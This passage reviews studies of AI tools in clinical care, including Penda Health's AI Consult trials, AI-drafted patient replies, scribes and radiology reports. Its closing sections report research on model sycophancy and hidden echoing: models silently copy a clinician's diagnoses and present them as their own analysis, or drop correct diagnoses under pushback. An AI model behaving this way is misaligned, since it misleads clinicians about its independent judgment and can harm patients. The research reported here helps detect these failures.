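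2. The record system sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It adds instructions about Kenyan guidelines, Penda's clinics and what counts as a serious problem.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinical officer can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up about a critical problem, which they must acknowledge before continuing.
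5. The clinical officer changes the record or leaves it as it is. A change triggers another check.

In this critic design, the AI comments on each step soon after the clinical officer takes it. The officer has therefore considered the diagnosis before seeing any objection, but may not yet have chosen a treatment. The record system also lets officers copy the AI's suggestions into their notes. When they do, the AI is acting as author on a small scale, as it does when someone accepts an autocomplete suggestion.

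Penda set the thresholds for each colour mainly by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, trigger a red alert because a diagnosis depends on them. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but clinical officers would have had to change their note-taking drastically to avoid them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that Penda also had to stop the AI from flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

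Timing was harder to get right. Penda first ran the check when the patient was sent to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. Some clinical officers also wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so a warning about a drug could arrive after the patient had received the drug. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached staff to write their notes during the visit.

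Warnings can also come too early. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason.

A well-timed AI warning can change a patient's care. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert about the boy's raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the boy would otherwise have gone home.

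### The 2025 study

Penda introduced the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Fifty-seven clinicians had AI Consult. For the other 49, it ran silently so the researchers could see what it would have flagged.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. The main results come from the last seven weeks of the study. The error rates below are estimated from the published reductions.

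| Type of error | Reduction with AI | 95% confidence interval | Estimated rate without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 28% → 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 35% → 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 57% → 49% |

By this standard, about half the visits with AI still had a treatment error. When two physicians on the panel rated the same visit, their agreement about what was an error was only modestly better than chance. This makes the absolute error rates uncertain, but it affects the comparison less because the same panel rated both groups.

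OpenAI had an interest in the result. It supplied the model, funded the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Several of the study's authors worked for OpenAI, and others for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have biased the findings, but an independent trial was still needed.

The tool did little until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians with the AI left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% but stayed around 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the AI also began to trigger fewer red alerts. Treatment errors were 4% less common with the AI in the first month,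 a difference that chance could explain, and 13% less common afterwards.

Penda staff file patient safety reports when they suspect harm or a near miss. There were 12 reports, seven from the AI group and five from the other. In three of the seven, the AI had given a warning that probably would have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. One concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died after the AI had repeatedly advised reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The clinician may never have seen these warnings, because this was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear.

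In three of the five reports from the other group, the AI had silently raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain, also died. In three more cases from the AI group, the AI failed to suggest a safer course. Penda's reviewers found no case where the AI's advice caused harm, but this is weak evidence of safety, because staff can report only the problems they notice.

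### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports the independent test, a randomised trial. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no role in the trial.

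The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, however, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not show that the AI helped.

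The raw and adjusted figures point in different directions. This can happen when the groups contain different mixes of clinics, as in this invented example:

| | Treatment failures without AI | Treatment failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 16 of 800 (2%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients attend clinic A, where failures are more common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

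The real trial had a similar imbalance. The 2025 study had divided clinicians within each clinic, but the trial's two groups drew very different shares of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman than at Pipeline for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was. A few clinical officers with many high-risk patients could have had the same effect.

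The estimates for individual clinics fit this explanation, since 14 of the 16 favoured the AI, but they are not independent of one another because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average. The adjusted figure is the better guide to the AI's effect, though it is still compatible with no effect. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw 2.2% and 2.0%, while Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

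### Good warnings that people did not follow

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged the AI's advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officers' responses were unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

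At most 232 of the 716 unjustified responses were outright refusals. In the remaining responses, at least 484, the clinical officer followed at least some of the advice. Many officers presumably fixed one problem and left another, perhaps by adding a missing diagnosis without ordering the corresponding test. A system that counts an alert as accepted whenever the clinician changes something would miss the problems left unfixed.

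Penda's red alerts were mostly sound, so false alarms can't be the main reason that clinical officers did not fully follow them. By contrast, doctors often had good reason to override rule-based prescribing alerts, and most of the AI recalls that arbitrators overruled in AIMS were false alarms. The Penda trial added no incentives to use the AI, and the earlier coaching had made a large difference to how many red alerts people resolved.

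The clinical officers had the authority to change their decisions, and the AI gave them relevant information in time to use it. The panel judged that they still usually failed to correct the problem properly. Keeping a person in charge therefore did not guarantee meaningful oversight. However, the panel worked from written records, and a clinical officer might have known, without recording it, that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already refused it.

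### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

The AI improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI. But more specific checks of care showed no improvement. Clinicians correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics for 42% of patients with a fever in the AI group and 46% in the other group. Clinical officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed in the AI group and 5.5% in the other. Chance could explain both differences.

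The AI may have improved clinical officers' notes more than their care. It checks the notes for gaps, so a clinical officer who fills them gets a better rating even if the patient receives the same treatment. Copying the AI's suggestions could have the same effect.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who read the notes and people who see the patient reach the same verdict. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria examined patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans did not affect anyone's care.

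The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI helped them give better care in 95% of visits. The physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and in a nearly equal share of the revised ones. The AI's feedback reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but it also led to more useless tests. For example, health workers added 27 anaemia tests, and only one was positive.

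Academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of the patients found errors in 63% of the original plans and a rate about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients found a reduction of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics may have been right in some cases. Much of the disagreement concerned untreated high blood pressure, and they had more training and may have better understood its long-term risks.

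The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the treating physician's, and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. A critic helps much less when people accept its mistakes almost as readily as its corrections. This may matter less at Penda, where reviewers judged most of the red alerts sound, but the Nigerian result is a good reason not to take better notes as proof of better care.

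Another possibility is that care did improve at Penda, but the trial was too small to detect the benefit. Many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up anyway, so a better decision often makes no difference to their recovery. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The adjusted result suggests a smaller benefit of about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Under the trial's assumptions, detecting a benefit of that size would take roughly 50,000 patients.

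Rarer outcomes would need even larger trials. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other, far too few to compare reliably. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000. A trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit, but that isn't evidence that there was one. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, and it was large enough for its results to make a benefit that big unlikely.

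A small benefit might still be worth having, because the AI cost only about 4 US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, which more than covers the model's fees, though not necessarily the cost of building the system and training staff. The effect on clinicians' time is less clear. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it, while in the trial it took 11 minutes in both groups.

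## AI-written messages and reports that clinicians approve

At Penda, clinicians write the record and the AI comments on it. Hospitals also use AI to draft visit notes, radiology reports and replies to patients, which a clinician then approves. More than 100 health systems were already using generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

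*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) describes a pilot at Ohio State University of a drafting tool from Epic, the hospital's electronic records supplier. A patient writes to the doctor through a portal, the website or app where patients also see their records. The software sends the message to a language model, along with the hospital's instructions and a few details from the patient's record, and the model drafts a reply. The doctor can use the draft, edit it or ignore it. No AI text reaches the patient if the doctor ignores the draft, but when the doctor starts from it, the AI is the author and the doctor checks its work.

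For general messages, the model in the pilot received the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but not their medicines or test results. Lee and another doctor reviewed 201 drafts and found that 26% had only strengths, 27% had only weaknesses, and the rest had both. Two of the six doctors in the pilot left early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool because checking and editing the drafts added to their mental work. The pilot used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so its drafts were probably much worse than a current model's.

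### Errors that doctors sent to patients

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in such drafts, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes it, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

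- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of the urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four. On average the doctors caught about a third of the errors, close to the 30% assumed for reviewers in the prescription example.

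Medical Economics reported that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 doctors must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A hospital would have been wrong to treat those edits as proof of careful reading. After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% called them safe to use.

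All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes without them. Some might have taken the child's illness for a stomach bug anyway. The patients were also fictional, and a doctor who knows a real family may read a message about their child more carefully. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts had an error. If errors are rarer in practice, the prevalence effect and complacency could make doctors even less likely to notice them.

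### Drafts change what doctors tell patients

A draft can also change a reply without introducing an outright error. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six radiation oncologists in Boston to answer questions from invented cancer patients. The doctors first wrote their own replies and later edited drafts by GPT-4. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

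The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to what the doctors wrote unaided. GPT-4 gave patients more education and advice on looking after themselves than the doctors did, but was less likely to tell them to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. With the drafts, agreement between doctors on the content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

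More agreement is an improvement if the drafts move doctors towards the right answer, but doctors would also agree more if they all copied the same mistake. The study did not test which replies were better for patients. Chen and colleagues suspected that doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. If so, a doctor's approval is a less independent check than it seems.

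The doctors considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send unedited, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one they saw a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. Two of the four errors that most doctors missed in the portal simulation also involved urgency.

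Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much a clinician would have to edit a draft to turn it into the reply they would have written. The Dartmouth researchers collected 146,000 portal conversations, set aside about 144,000 to train models, and tested drafts on about 700 messages. A judge model compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It measured how much of the draft the clinician could keep (precision) and how much of the clinician's reply the draft contained (recall).

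Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43% on 100 partly synthetic messages. Seegmiller and colleagues combined precision and recall into a single score and concluded that the best models would reduce editing by 25–26%. The reduction was 24% when they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, so the model's draft was about as useful as a colleague's, and much of the editing came from differences between clinicians rather than from errors.

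By this measure, a clinician would delete about four-fifths of Gemini's draft. Yet the Boston oncologists' edited replies were almost as long as GPT-4's drafts. The messages and models differed, but the contrast suggests doctors approve a lot of material they would not have written. An estimate of the editing needed to make a draft match the doctor's own reply is therefore a poor predictor of how much the doctor will edit.

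The drafts also contained few questions. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies but only 2% of drafts from small models without special training. For questions about medicines, the figures were 30% and 5%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who only checks whether the draft is accurate could easily approve it without thinking of that question.

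### Do drafted replies save time?

Dartmouth warned in its announcement that doctors may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing replies, but the researchers didn't time any doctors. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guessed that a draft would help substantially only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it.

Studies of tools in use have found small or inconsistent time savings. Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%, though TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* noted that reviewing and editing might offset this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Many felt less burdened even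 though measured time savings were inconsistent.

Better models may change this. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to edit the newer drafts less, but the study did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

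### AI-written visit notes

Clinicians should find it easier to check notes drafted by an AI scribe, which listens to the consultation, because they took part in the conversation and know for themselves what the note should contain. Older evidence from speech-recognition software is encouraging. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than the doctors in the portal simulation achieved. But a language model's errors may be harder to spot, because invented text can read perfectly well, while a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense.

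In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues had physicians at the University of California, Davis, assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes during a 2024 pilot. The drafts left out something the physician would have included in 18% of cases and contained invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. For example, one draft included a mistaken instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin.

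The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. They had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so they may have read the notes they didn't edit. But individual physicians changed between 2% and 69% of the words on average, and differences between specialties probably explain only part of that range. The study gives an error rate only for the AI's drafts, because nobody checked the finished notes.

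Most of the edits clinicians make to AI drafts are substantive. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Tests and procedures featured in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30% and medicines in 27%, while only 7% involved tone or expressions of certainty. One clinician changed a twice-daily dose of Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. The sample included only notes with edits, so it doesn't show how many errors clinicians miss.

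In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. They deleted nothing from at least half the notes. The drafts may have contained little that was wrong, or the clinicians may have been more willing to fill gaps than to question what the AI had written.

Published error rates for scribes are hard to compare because they depend on who counts the errors and how strictly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to find and verify errors in the 565 resulting notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where none was possible. When the researchers varied the standard of proof on a sample of the notes,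 the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. The lead author works for Composo, an AI company, but the team published its prompts and evidence so that others can repeat the count.

Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a scribe vendor in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. A fair test of a scribe would have the same reviewers compare signed AI notes with signed notes that doctors wrote themselves.

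AI scribes may not save much editing time either. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians wrote some notes with AI and some without. Their median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, a difference that chance could explain. They finished AI-assisted notes hours earlier, apparently because they started them sooner.

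### Drafting and proofreading radiology reports

Radiology departments use AI both as an author, to draft reports that radiologists correct, and as a critic, to proofread reports that radiologists write.

The best evidence on drafting comes from real patient care at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in the Chicago area. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with the same number they had written before they had the tool. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who reviewed 800 of the reports, without knowing which had started as AI drafts, found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the others.

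This was not a randomised trial, and counting later corrections misses errors that nobody noticed. But the radiologists clearly edited the drafts before signing them. The number of word changes was typically about 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays.

More recent AI drafts come close to the accuracy of radiologists' own reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers found critical errors in 4.6% of AI reports and 3.0% of radiologists' reports. By the author formula, radiologists correcting these drafts would have to catch about 35% of the critical errors, without adding any, to match the reports they write themselves.

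In a small experiment for *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), one radiologist checked 100 AI reports against the images and found significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist checked the reports again with the AI's step-by-step reasoning also on view, and found errors in the same eight and three more. The first check therefore caught at most 73% of the faulty reports. The median time per report rose from 24.5 seconds in the first check to 42.5 in the second. Checking the reports a second time may have helped as much as seeing the reasoning did.

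Most of the AI proofreaders tested read only the text of the report. They can detect that a fracture is on the left in one sentence and on the right in another, but not that the radiologist overlooked a fracture.

False alarms are common when few reports contain errors. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an AI proofreader on 1,000 reports that the hospital's records did not mark as wrong. With a single prompt, it flagged 12 reports with real errors and 179 without. The researchers then used a small model to extract each report's findings and conclusions, and a larger one to list possible errors and recheck each one separately. This version found 14 real errors and raised 74 false alarms. Reviewers examined only the flagged reports, so the number of errors the proofreader missed is unknown.

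Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had much better results with 95,582 Chinese reports. Senior radiologists found text errors in 4.6% of them. The AI flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. In a test on 300 faulty reports, it identified 96% of the errors, while three radiologists identified 45% to 67% and took about ten times as long.

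The gap between the two studies comes partly from how common errors were. If only 1.4% of reports had been faulty, as in Kim and colleagues' study, roughly 70% of the flags from Wang's proofreader would have been right. Wang and colleagues also counted typing and numbering mistakes, which are easier to detect than clinical contradictions. Other models have done worse. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) reported that two general-purpose models failed at the task when given no examples.

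| | AI drafts, radiologist corrects | AI proofreads the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI examines | The image | Usually only the text |
| Effect on errors | No change in accuracy in live use (Huang) | 14 (Kim) to 46 (Wang) faulty reports found per 1,000, in tests on old reports |
| Time per report | About 29 seconds saved (Huang) | About 5 seconds added, if each flag takes a minute to review (estimate from Kim) |
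| False alarms | False findings appear in the draft, and the radiologist has to remove them | About 5 (Wang) to 74 (Kim) per 1,000 reports |

These results do not show which design leaves fewer errors. There appears to be no randomised trial that compares the two directly and checks the finished reports against the images. The proofreading studies did not test whether radiologists act on the flags. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that success at finding errors in old reports is not evidence of fewer errors in live reporting.

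Current evidence that AI saves time is stronger for drafting than for proofreading, but proofreading is a cheap way to catch slips in the text. A department could use both, since an AI proofreader can check reports drafted by either AI or a person. But a department mainly worried about missed fractures would need an AI critic that examines the image, like those used in breast screening.

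## Who judges first

Anchoring is the influence of a first opinion on whoever judges next. It can affect an AI as well as a person, because a language model's answer depends on all the text it receives. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may settle on it too quickly, and so may an AI that reads the doctor's first.

Whether the human or the AI judges first is a separate question from which of them writes the work. A doctor can look at an AI's diagnosis before thinking about the case and still write the whole decision, so that none of the AI's text is kept by default. When the AI is the author, a careful reviewer can write down an answer before opening its draft. Evidence about order therefore can't settle which design is better, but it helps explain how errors get through each one.

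### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) is the most direct test of whether it matters if the person or the language model judges first. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

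The doctors used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers customised with written instructions. It analysed the case, listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised both. Twenty-seven doctors had the AI from the start. In an arrangement close to the critic design, the other 43 answered first with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI and either revised or kept them.

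| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Doctors did better with AI in either order than without it. Those who saw the AI first scored three points higher than those who saw it second, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better (1.1% to 16%), or about a third of a point out of four.

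The 8.9% result matters because it concerns the answers that would affect a patient, but it is less certain than it looks because it was one of several secondary comparisons. The researchers also seem to have treated each case as a separate observation, although each doctor completed about four. Treating them this way can make chance differences look significant.

The 75% baseline also has a weakness, because it comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI second. Part of their rise to 82% might have come simply from looking at the case again. After they saw the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

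Everett and colleagues report the AI's own score as 87% in their results but 90% in their abstract, and they don't explain the difference. The 87% is probably the average and the 90% a rounded median, which they give as 89.5% in their discussion. The abstract uses averages for the doctors' scores, so its comparison slightly exaggerates the AI's lead. Both figures are based on only 30 AI answers.

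An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases and found almost no benefit from AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors with ordinary GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the better result in their trial. They may be right, but their doctors also had more practice with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

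### When the critic has read the doctor's answer

While running the sessions, one of the researchers noticed that the AI's analysis often resembled what the doctor had just pasted in. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's input. To check whether it did, Everett and colleagues took 29 AI analyses from each group, matched by case, and compared them with the lists written by doctors who had answered first.

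When the AI had seen the doctor's list, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sample, compared with 3% when it had not. It also repeated all of the doctor's next steps in 52% of the sample when it had seen them, compared with 24% when it had not. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers did this check after the trial, on only two of the six cases, and it doesn't show whether the repeated diagnoses were wrong.

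When an AI copies a doctor's answer, their agreement is no check on that answer, and the copying can be hard to notice. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no decisions, their errors are unrelated, and a second doctor, also wrong 10% of the time, settles their disagreements. The first doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer in 1% of cases and disagree in 18%, so 2.8% of final decisions are wrong. If the AI instead copies the first doctor half the time, 6.4% are wrong. Disagreements also halve, so the system would appear to the hospital to be working better.

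Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They first reused doctors' answers from the Everett trial to test GPT-4o. The model's list included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses 8% of the time when it worked alone and 79% of the time when it had seen them. They then gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models at various settings, 21 versions in all. Each version saw a case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or with a misleading list. The misleading lists omitted the correct diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose.

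The expert's list helped every version, raising the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points on average. Some of that gain is copying, since the list contained the correct diagnosis. The misleading list reduced the share by 5 points on average.

An AI critic is meant to catch what the doctor missed, so the results with the misleading list are a fair guide to how much less it catches when it reads the doctor's work first. GPT-5, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time when working alone and 65.1% of the time after seeing a list that omitted it. GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell, so this weakness isn't inevitable, and a hospital should test for it in the model it plans to use.

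### Echoing and sycophancy

Everett and colleagues link the echoing to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement and flattery highly. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model acting as the doctor ranked the correct diagnosis first, but replaced it within one turn with "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented, after a simulated patient professed to believe in it.

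Lopez and colleagues distinguish echoing from sycophancy because a doctor can usually see a model agreeing with them. If the model abandons its diagnosis as soon as the doctor objects, the doctor has some reason to doubt it. If the model instead uses the doctor's list without saying so and presents the result as its own analysis, the doctor can't see the influence. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tests models with a false medical claim placed either in the first question or after the model has answered correctly. A critic that receives a finished treatment plan is like a model given the claim in the first question, because it never produces an answer uninfluenced by the plan that someone could compare with its critique.

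The danger is greater because people anchor too. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which a doctor's mistaken suggestion steers the model, and the model's confident answer then seems to confirm it. The doctor would be more certain of the mistake than if they had worked alone.

Making a model stubborn is a poor solution. Lopez and colleagues had models discuss diagnoses with simulated clinicians who argued against them. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, and when its diagnosis was wrong, it always accepted a correct argument. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but accepted a correct argument only 26–28% of the time. The stubborn model would be more useful as a critic, because its objections would at least reflect its own assessment,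 but less useful to a doctor who wanted to discuss the case.

When the researchers added a statement to the instructions that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, three models recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists, and still benefited from good ones. A hospital could add such a statement automatically.

Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal suggestions in at least one run, but only 5% in most runs. A doctor who would otherwise run the model once would gain less than those figures suggest, because the 32% includes suggestions that appeared in any of the 20 runs. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps.

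### The cost of seeing the AI's opinion first

If the AI judges first, the doctor's answer can't bias it, but the doctor may anchor on the AI's opinion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately. The other eight recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the results, and could then revise it.

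The AI displayed a red triangle beside a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it. Radiologists who gave an opinion before seeing the triangles reported 40% and 25%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the triangle itself probably caused much of the larger difference in the first group.

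Whether the anchoring helped depended on whether the AI was right. On findings where experts usually agree, these were the results:

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist's opinion first | 94% | 66% |

Across all findings, accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's opinion immediately and 90% when they gave their own first, a difference too small to confirm in this study. The AI alone scored 94%, and because it made relatively few errors, seeing its opinion first did little harm on average. The radiologists also showed little sign of anchoring on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because they put more effort into those.

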